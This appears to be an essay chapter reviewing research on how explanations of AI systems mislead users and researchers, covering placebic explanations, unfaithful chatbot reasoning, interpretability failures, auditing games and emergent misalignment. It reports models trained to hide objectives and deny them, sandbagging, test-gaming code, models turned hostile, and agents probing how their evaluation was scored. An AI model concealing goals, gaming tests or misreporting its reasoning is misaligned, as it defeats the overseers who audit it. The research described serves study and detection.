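Langer and colleagues found that an empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. They concluded that people respond to the form of a reason when little is at stake, and start to consider its content when agreeing would take some effort.

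Popular accounts often leave out the large favours and describe "because" as a magic word. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, objects that the data are too noisy to support even the more careful conclusion about small favours. Across both kinds of favour, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. For small favours alone, the increase was 33 points, with a standard error of 14. That is just over two standard errors, but researchers who can make many comparisons in a small sample will often find a difference that large by chance.

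The published test for small favours compares people who heard no reason with everyone who heard either an empty or a real one, so the real reason contributes to the result. An exact test on just the 30 people who heard no reason or the empty one gives p = 0.08. In addition, one of the two experimenters knew what the team expected to find.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used the same method but did not reproduce the result. People were less willing to let someone go first "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they must have paid attention to the reason. Folkes changed the wording, so this is only a partial replication, and a selfish reason may put people off when an empty one doesn't. Langer's team replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the one their study is famous for.

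### "Necessary for the algorithm"

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the copier experiment to a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch.

Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten learned how the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs, and how certain its recommendations were.

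| Participants who… | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the groups were so small. The gap between eight and six in the second row could easily be due to chance, but most people felt they understood the algorithm after reading text that contained no information about it.

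The choice of salad is harder to interpret, because the "empty" text contained a claim about the salad as well as an empty reason. Users read in one message that they would get the best result from the recommended meal, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. To test the effect of an empty reason by itself, the researchers would have had to make the same promise to all three groups.

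Later studies had mixed results. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shymanski and others in which users found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* reports an experiment in which a chatbot's answers came with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although they may have checked because they already had doubts.

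By contrast, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.

These results may differ because some bad explanations are easier to recognise than others. If a program labels a photograph "dog" and highlights a patch of sky as its reason, people can easily see that something is wrong. But a sentence about "the algorithm" doesn't look wrong, and readers can't tell that a citation is random unless they open it.

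### Made-up reasons for Eurovision songs

A false explanation can be as hard to recognise as a random citation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but are unrelated to how a system reached its answer. Each of their 80 participants guessed whether ten past Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. They could read the lyrics and listen to 20 seconds of each song before guessing. They then saw an AI's predictions and could change their guesses. Half also read an explanation of each prediction.

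No AI made the predictions. The researchers set them so that half were right and so that they disagreed with about half of each participant's correct guesses. For each song, they picked a random line of the lyrics and had ChatGPT write an explanation as if that line had influenced the prediction most. If any plausible explanation persuades people, participants who read these should have switched to the predicted answers more often.

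| Result | No explanation | Bogus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People who switched to the AI's answer at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Average share of disagreements in which people switched | 8% | 8% |
| The same, when their first guess was right | 9% | 7% |
| Median rating of trust (−2 to 2) | −0.55 | −0.22 |

People who read the explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI but were no more inclined to follow it. Spillner and colleagues found no statistically reliable differences in switching, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so the results are weak evidence that bogus explanations reduce reliance. They are better evidence against a large persuasive effect, because 30 of the 40 people without explanations never switched, so many more people could have switched if explanations were persuasive. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share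 of people who switched runs from 25 percentage points lower with explanations to 10 points higher.

The two groups also differed before anyone saw an explanation. The group that would later get explanations guessed 70% of the songs correctly, compared with 63% in the other group, and took longer to guess. Its members may have kept their guesses because they had thought about them more.

Guessing first may have mattered too, because someone who has already committed to an answer may need a stronger reason to give it up. In Marusich and colleagues' study, participants saw the AI's prediction before deciding, and neutral explanations did make them follow it more often. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compares the two procedures. Lukassen and colleagues cite it as evidence that people's stated trust can differ from how much they rely on a system.

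Participants could ignore the AI's advice without seeing through its explanations. Most of the 23 participants who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned things like the singer's emotive delivery, although the researchers had said that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. One person noticed that the explanations made sense individually but contradicted each other. A chatbot user could look for such contradictions by asking for explanations of several similar answers and comparing them.

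### True of the model, false of the world

The Eurovision explanations would have misled anyone who believed them. A true explanation can also mislead people who mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. Counterfactual explanations are particularly easy to misread this way.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 employees rent a penthouse. Of those 100, 90 earn at least £30,000, as do 405 of the other 900. An AI system that has learned this pattern will predict a high salary for anyone who rents a penthouse and a low one for anyone who doesn't. It is then true of Tom, who earns less and lives in a small flat, that the system would have predicted a high salary if he had rented a penthouse. But if renting a penthouse has no effect on pay, the relevant chances are

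high salary, among people who rent a penthouse = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%

high salary, if we moved random employees into penthouses = (90 + 405) ÷ 1,000 = 49.5%

The system can use the 90% to make good predictions. But Tom would be foolish to act on it to get a higher salary, because moving house would change the prediction but not his pay. A counterfactual from a lender's software is different, because the software decides who gets a loan. A change that alters its output also alters what happens to the applicant.

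Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people confuse the two. In their first experiment, 93 people in the UK and Ireland considered how a friend called Tom could raise his salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had predicted from nine factors that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For example, they read that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

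For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would expect people with, say, an office plant to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom buy one to try to increase his salary. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations did not reliably change what participants expected (p = 0.36), but they did make participants more willing to recommend action (p < 0.001).

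The effect was small (eta squared was 0.03). It was not statistically detectable for education or for working in the public or private sector, where people were already willing to recommend a change. Tešić and Hahn treat a recommendation as a measure of causal belief, but someone might recommend a plant because it is cheap and harmless. Also, according to the invented system's explanations, each of the nine changes would reverse its prediction on its own, which may have made even the plant look important.

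In the second experiment, with 271 people, the explanations again made participants more willing to recommend action. Before answering, half of the participants also saw a note warning that a factor can be correlated with salary without causing it. Among people who had read explanations, those who saw the note were less willing to recommend action than those who didn't (p = 0.01), and no more willing than people who had seen only the prediction.

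The note is easy to add, but it may have worked partly by showing participants which answers the researchers thought were right. Asking them again a week later, without the note, would help rule this out. Tom also can't learn from a general warning which factors do affect his pay. A good correction would reduce confidence in the office plant but not in a master's degree, which may well lead to a better job. Tešić and Hahn report that recommendations were lower with the note for almost all the factors, so it may have made people more cautious in general without helping them recognise the real causes.

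### The reasoning that chatbots display

Some chatbots display long reasoning before their answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached the answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can also influence the answer, since models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps.

But the displayed reasoning may not be what the model used to reach its answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites evidence that reasoning models often leave out factors they use, and that they sometimes reach an answer before writing much of the reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) also starts from evidence that this text does not faithfully represent the model's computations, and raises the concern that people still use it to decide whether to trust an answer.

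Researchers can look for omissions by adding something to a question that ought not to affect the answer. Suppose a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions twice, once as they stand and once with a remark that a professor favours answer C. With the remark, the model switches to C on 50 questions, and its displayed reasoning mentions the professor in 20 of those cases. The omission rate is then

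1 − 20 ÷ 50 = 60%

This calculation ignores the fact that the model picks each word partly at random. If asking the same questions again without the remark would switch ten answers to C anyway, the remark caused only about 40 of the 50 changes. If all 20 mentions were among those 40, the omission rate would be 50%. A user who sees only one answer can't make this comparison, so she might read a sensible paragraph about chemistry without knowing that the same model would have chosen B without the remark about the professor.

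A model's written reasoning can also include steps that had no influence on its answer. Suppose a model planning a journey notes that the meeting starts at ten, that the traveller dislikes early mornings and that fares fall after half past eight, then recommends the 8.40 train. Most readers would assume that the time of the meeting mattered. To check, a researcher can delete the sentence about the meeting, let the model continue from the edited text and see whether it still recommends the 8.40, repeating the test several times to allow for chance. If the recommendation changes only when she deletes the sentence about fares, those readers understood the argument but were wrong about what caused the recommendation.

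People's explanations call for caution too. Wang notes that people can't always observe what shaped their judgements, and that they will give convincing reasons for choices they never made if researchers secretly swap the outcome. These failings don't make a chatbot's explanations any more reliable.

Wang's paper is mainly about language models that explain human decisions, but its test also works here. The test is whether a weaker system could have produced the same evidence. Suppose a second program sees only the question and the chatbot's answer, with no access to what produced the answer, and writes reasoning that readers find just as convincing. Readers' finding the chatbot's own reasoning convincing would then be no evidence that it is faithful.

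### Feeling that one understands

By Bayes' rule, the feeling of having understood is likewise evidence of a real explanation only to the extent that people have it more often after real explanations than after empty ones.

In Eiband and colleagues' experiment, six in ten people felt they understood after reading a real explanation, and eight in ten did after reading an empty one. The ratio of these rates is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, so taken literally, feeling that one understood was slight evidence that the explanation was empty. With ten people per group, the true ratio could well be above 1. But if eight in ten people really feel they understand after reading an empty explanation, the ratio can't be higher than 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, even if every real explanation produces the feeling. Someone who thought an explanation equally likely to be real or empty should then be at most 56% sure that it was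 real after feeling they understood it.

Asking people to use what they have learned is a better test. Someone who has read the nutrition app's real explanation can work out that the plan would probably change if the mother weighed ten kilos less, but someone who knows only that her weight is "necessary for the algorithm" can't tell how it would change. They may not realise this until they try to answer, much as people discovered how little they knew about zippers when they had to explain them.

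Lukassen and colleagues used tasks of this kind to test written explanations of electricity forecasts, with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for human readers. The explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the five tasks. In one task, the models judged how large the error in a forecast was likely to be. They were right 42% of the time with the underlying figures alone and 39% with a written explanation as well, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another task, the explanations seemed to make the models worse at recognising forecasts that were unreliable because the inputs were unusual. Human readers might respond differently.

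A person can correctly predict what a system will do without knowing why it does it. A ChatGPT user who had noticed that the Nerdy personality kept mentioning goblins could have predicted that it would do so again without knowing about the reward signal that produced the behaviour.

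## How researchers explain model behaviour they do not understand

Researchers can investigate a model in ways that ordinary users can't, such as retraining it on different data, switching off part of it, or recording its internal activity while it writes. They also have interpretability tools, which are methods for using a model's inputs, outputs or internal states to find out what produced its behaviour. However, experiments with these tools suggest that trained people make some of the same mistakes as everyone else.

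### A jump at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in its training data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age in the dataset, so the model learned that 38-year-olds were especially likely to earn a lot.

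Some participants used SHAP, a feature attribution method. The others used a tool that displays a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(working hours) + …

Each contribution depends on only one feature, so the tool can draw it as a curve. The curve for age jumped at 38, but only four of the 11 data scientists noticed this fault. The researchers had planted it and three others, including government employees listed under three different names. Participants noticed 11 of a possible 44 faults, even though the researchers asked about the affected features and counted any expression of doubt as noticing. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

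One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart did show what the model had learned, but the participant accepted the pattern on that basis instead of asking where it came from. Others trusted the tools for being popular and freely available.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to mention a suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across both groups, about two thirds rated it as ready. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to accept the rearranged charts.

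Everyone in both studies had a tool, so the results can't show whether people would have done better or worse without one. Survey participants also faced no consequences for recommending a bad model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes evaluating explanations by the decisions they lead to. For a developer fixing a model, the measure would be the repaired model's accuracy on new cases, which doesn't depend on how well she feels she understands it.

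Researchers still sometimes assume, without checking, that a wrong explanation will mislead experts. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) studies false but well-written accounts of what an AI agent is doing. The paper acknowledges that it did not test whether such accounts mislead the people operating the agent, and suggests that even a study with about ten participants would help.

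### Looking for a cue nobody has mentioned

Kaur and colleagues directed participants to the features that contained faults, but an engineer inspecting a new model usually has no such help. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that seems to detect arthritis in knee X-rays but has learned to recognise a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The tag is a spurious cue because it predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

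To test whether explanations would reveal such a cue, the researchers trained some image classifiers to rely on one and others to ignore it. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a classifier as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images changed the prediction to the associated category more than 85% of the time.

The team tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution maps highlight parts of an image. Concept activation measures how much the model's prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes. Training point ranking orders the training images by their influence on the prediction.

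These methods could often confirm that a classifier relied on a visible cue if the researchers already knew what to look for, though the blurred background was difficult to detect even then. An unknown cue is harder to find. If the engineer inspects only X-rays without a tag, no map can highlight one, and concept activation won't reveal that the model relies on tags unless she thinks to test for them.

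Feature attribution also produced false alarms. All the images contained a tag, and the table shows how closely one method's maps matched a map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Images | Classifier relied on the tag | Classifier ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
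| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

When the classifier ignored the tag in the dog photographs, this method highlighted the tag slightly more, and the three other attribution methods highlighted it slightly less. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag would therefore have little reason to conclude that the classifier was using it.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

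| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who were not warned, because those people never clearly rejected the faulty classifier. Clear rejection is a demanding standard. Among the people who were not warned, those who saw explanations gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw none, a statistically significant difference for all three methods. The explanations may have made people doubtful without making them confident enough to reject the classifier. But the ranking of training images also lowered ratings of the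 sound classifier, so it may have made people more cautious in general.

Later work qualifies and supports these findings. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduced a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues, and concluded that some explanations may reveal such cues. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes an experiment with watermarks, concluded that attribution methods respond to how conspicuous a feature is, not to how useful it is for the task. If so, this could explain the false alarms, because a hospital tag stands out whether or not the classifier uses it.

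Tools can be more useful when experts know which concepts ought to matter. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes models that learn concepts specified by experts and use them to reach a result. In a study of knee X-rays by Koh and others, such a model performed significantly better after experts edited its predictions. But experts have to choose the concepts first, and those concepts often don't carry over to another task.

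### Auditing a model with something to hide

A language model can do so many things that an investigator may not know which behaviour to look for. Auditing games make this problem measurable. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another tries to discover it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model that had been trained to pursue high scores from reward systems and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the objective. People can therefore sometimes find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. In another game, run by Jordan Taylor and others, investigators who could only send the models inputs and read their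 outputs failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent powered by Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For instance, one model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and another praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. The models had also learned not to disclose their hidden behaviours.

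The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of every attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
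| Replies whose opening words were chosen in advance | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A version of the model that researchers had altered internally to be more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful versions, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the attempts in which it could have asked the model to continue a text, it never did. The agent behaved like the students who could have asked for an explanation of a rental price but didn't, although its reasons may have been different.

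Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped with some models. One was a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into features that people can try to label. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, but in eight of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation and criticism of governments. However, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts when the second AI model wrote prompts for it, without access to the biased model's internal activity.

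Finding a clue is also easier than working out what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries directly described a model's growing enthusiasm, and the agent misread it as flattery.

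Some tools made the agent perform worse by giving it false leads. The model that researchers had altered to be more honest often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating them. When the agent read summaries from the other auditor, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of those attempts it tested ideas from the summaries. A human investigator could make the same mistake by relying on a tool's output instead of asking her own questions.

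The tools worked much better on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it than on models that had learned it from example conversations. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of model is more like a commercial system with an accidental fault.

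Their scoring is also more generous than real work would be, because every model had something to find and wrong guesses carried no penalty. A researcher with ten suspicions about a commercial model would have to work out which, if any, were right. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that more capable agents may use the tools better. The experiment did not measure how well people would do with the tools.

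### A dead salmon and a random network

A tool can also produce convincing evidence of something that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found activity in parts of the salmon's brain that seemed related to the emotional content of the pictures.

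The researchers had run a great many tests without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan covers 10,000 small regions and each has a 5% chance of showing a relationship by accident, an average of 500 regions will seem to respond even though the fish is dead.

Similar false findings occur with AI models. A language model's internal numbers are random before training, so it can't have learned anything about language. But when researchers searched the activity of an untrained version of the model BERT, they found apparent links to whether film reviews were positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity, could also tell the reviews apart better than chance.

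The probe's success is easier to explain than the salmon result. Even an untrained model responds to the same word in a consistent way, so a probe can learn which patterns go with words like "awful". The information comes from the review, and the model only scrambles it. Researchers who compared the probe with random guessing could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to recognise opinions.

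A better control is to run the same tool on many copies of the model with random internal numbers. Researchers can then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on the trained model. If 30 of 100 random copies do at least as well, p is 31 ÷ 101, or about 0.31, and the result is no evidence that training mattered. If none do, p is 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01.

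*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this control to three tasks, using 100 random copies for each:

| Task | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Telling positive film reviews from negative ones | every layer did better | no layer was reliably better |
| Identifying parts of speech | every layer did better | only the middle layers were reliably better |
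| Locating places from their names | every layer did better | the final layers were reliably better |

The third test randomised only the later layers and left unchanged the numbers that represent individual words. Those numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in places' locations. Training had added some geographical information, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

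A probe that does better on a trained model than on the random copies shows that the trained model contains some information, but the model may not use it. The model may also have learned something even if the probe's advantage isn't statistically reliable. With the film reviews, the advantage was never reliable, but it tended to grow in later layers.

Other tools have the same weakness. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites studies in which attribution maps still looked plausible after researchers had randomised the model, and others in which sparse autoencoders found features that seemed meaningful in untrained models. A person who looks through enough examples of a feature's activity can often think of a label for it. The paper therefore calls it a key challenge for the field to distinguish a model's real computations from the stories people impose on them.

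### When two explanations both pass the test

Researchers often test an explanation by changing part of the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Such a test gives stronger evidence than a correlation, but it can still mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a tiny system in which two parts do the same job.

Suppose a model refuses a request if either part A or part B detects the word "poison", and both parts always detect it. A researcher who switches off A sees no change, because B still works, and may conclude that A is irrelevant. Another who switches off B may conclude the same about B. If one researcher instead keeps only A and the other keeps only B, both will find that the model still refuses. The first will report that A explains the refusals, and the second that B does. Both explanations fit all the observations, and neither is simpler.

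To settle the matter, the researchers need to activate each part when the word is absent. If activating A makes the model refuse a harmless request, B can't be the whole explanation. If activating B also makes it refuse, the model has two routes to a refusal, and neither part is the whole explanation.

Real models have far more parts, and researchers may not know which ones can replace each other. When researchers alter a pattern of internal activity, they may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and still produce the expected change in behaviour. They may then think they have found the usual cause when they have only found a way to control the output. The paper cites work by Makelov and others on an interpretability illusion of this kind.

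Even a correct explanation might have limited practical use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a change that steers one model may not work on another, and describes a clear gap between explaining a model's mechanism and reliably controlling it.

### Insecure code and a model that turned hostile

Emergent misalignment was a surprising result, and researchers have since proposed and tested several explanations for it. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others trained language models to write code with security weaknesses. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* recounts that the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, such as by encouraging users to harm themselves and saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect was particularly strong in GPT-4o.

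Before publishing, the team asked researchers who didn't know the result to predict what would happen, and those researchers did not expect it. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted it either. But after the team announced the result, some people said it was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes one who argued that a model trained to undermine human interests in one area would naturally do so in others.

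That argument may be correct, but it is much easier to think of once people know the answer. Someone could have argued just as plausibly that training on code would affect only code. Evans describes the survey as small, but it matters because it recorded what people expected beforehand.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two comparisons from the original experiment. Training on secure code did not make the models hostile, so further training on code was not enough to cause the change. Training on insecure code presented as educational did not make them hostile either, so the weaknesses in the code can't be the whole cause, and the apparent reason for writing it must matter too.

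One explanation, suggested by the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that the training wears away the model's earlier safety training, which would account for why the bad behaviour was so broad. However, *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) reports the same effect in models that have not yet been trained on human preferences and so have less safety training to lose. Erosion could still contribute in finished models, but is unlikely to be the only cause.

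Another explanation is that the model learns to play a certain kind of character. Someone who secretly gives a customer unsafe code is probably malicious, but someone who writes it for a security class probably isn't. A model that has learned to imitate the malicious person might act maliciously in other conversations too. This explanation fits the educational comparison well.

OpenAI found further evidence when it repeated the experiment. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for 80,000 Hours, writes that the model's displayed reasoning mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona". This is suggestive, but displayed reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, so researchers have also looked inside models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miles Wang and others that used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to problematic behaviour. Its title, *Persona features control emergent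 misalignment*, is also its conclusion.

Evans's team also tested whether a model would adopt a character without training on any malicious examples. They trained one on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as his favourite composer. According to Qureshi, the model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him. This shows that a model can infer a character from indirect evidence, but not that the model trained on insecure code did so.

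The idea of a character doesn't explain why training produces general hostility when the model could have learned only to write bad code. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarises a later experiment that compared the two outcomes. The broadly hostile version fitted the training examples better and was less easily disturbed by small changes to the model, so training would tend to find it first. If the summary is accurate, this complements the explanation by character, which describes what the model learns, by explaining why the model learns it.

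Evans also attributes the behaviour partly to training that rewards malice in one area and does nothing to encourage good behaviour elsewhere. Researchers could test this by mixing ordinary helpful conversations into the training data, which should make the hostility less general. The result would not distinguish between the explanations, though, because helpful examples could protect earlier safety training, make a malicious character fit the data less well, or both.

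The hostility may also come partly from a tendency that models already have. A personal blog post, also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, discusses results by Afonin in which examples in a prompt produced similar behaviour without retraining. The effect was robust only when the model had no standing instructions, and telling the model to put safety first reduced it considerably. According to the post, these results suggest that training on insecure code makes an existing tendency easier to trigger rather than creating a new one. This is one person's reading, but it fits the idea that models learn many characters from their original training text.

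### Spiritual talk between copies of Claude

Researchers have made less progress in explaining what happens when two copies of Claude talk to each other without a human. In 2025, Anthropic reported that these conversations tended to drift towards profuse gratitude and increasingly abstract spiritual or meditative language. The company called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points, so the name describes where the conversations end up but doesn't explain why.

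Similar talk in earlier conversations with people had an obvious cause. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how one human introduced consciousness and Buddhism and repeatedly encouraged Claude to go further. Nobody does this when two copies of Claude talk to each other.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had six models from different companies hold 60-message conversations with copies of themselves. Several models, not only Claude, reached the state that Anthropic had described, so something unique to Anthropic's training can't be the whole cause. The behaviour could still have a common source, since companies train on much of the same text, which may now include reports about Claude's conversations.

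The drift might come from feedback. Suppose each reply is 2% warmer than the message before it. Nobody would notice this in a single reply, but after 60 replies the warmth would more than triple (1.02⁶⁰ = 3.3). A human would probably interrupt this by changing the subject or leaving, whereas a copy of the model has the same tendency and reinforces it. This could explain why the conversations become more extreme, but not why they become spiritual instead of, say, funny.

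The spiritual content might come from the training text, in which people who talk at length about consciousness often turn to religion and meditation. It might also come from later training that rewards models for being warm and agreeable. Researchers could test the second possibility by comparing how copies of a model talk to each other before and after that training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after its later training, but only on its answers to a questionnaire. The training made the model describe the world as less good, less safe and less alive, so such training doesn't make every model's outlook more blissful.

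Other experiments could interrupt the conversations halfway through with a practical question, such as one about train times. If the question stops the drift for good, the cause is probably how the messages build on each other. If the models answer it and soon return to gratitude and meditation, they probably tend strongly towards those subjects whenever they have no task. Researchers would also need to judge transcripts without knowing which experiment they came from, because someone looking for spiritual themes could easily find them in a long exchange of polite goodbyes.

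In the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, these conversations made the models' later answers safer, and the safest answers followed conversations that reached the blissful state. This finding makes the cause of the drift more important to know, but does not identify it. No published explanation of the drift appears to be as specific as OpenAI's explanation of the goblins.

### Motives as a research tool

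Researchers, like lay users, often describe models in terms of beliefs and motives. Lopez-Sola and colleagues say that a model believes something if treating it as having that belief helps explain and predict its behaviour. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the AI evaluation organisation METR inferred in August 2026 that the apparent motive of the agents in the incident was to understand how their test was scored. METR based this on the agents' reasoning and messages.

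A motive can usefully summarise behaviour, but the motive itself may also need explaining. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.
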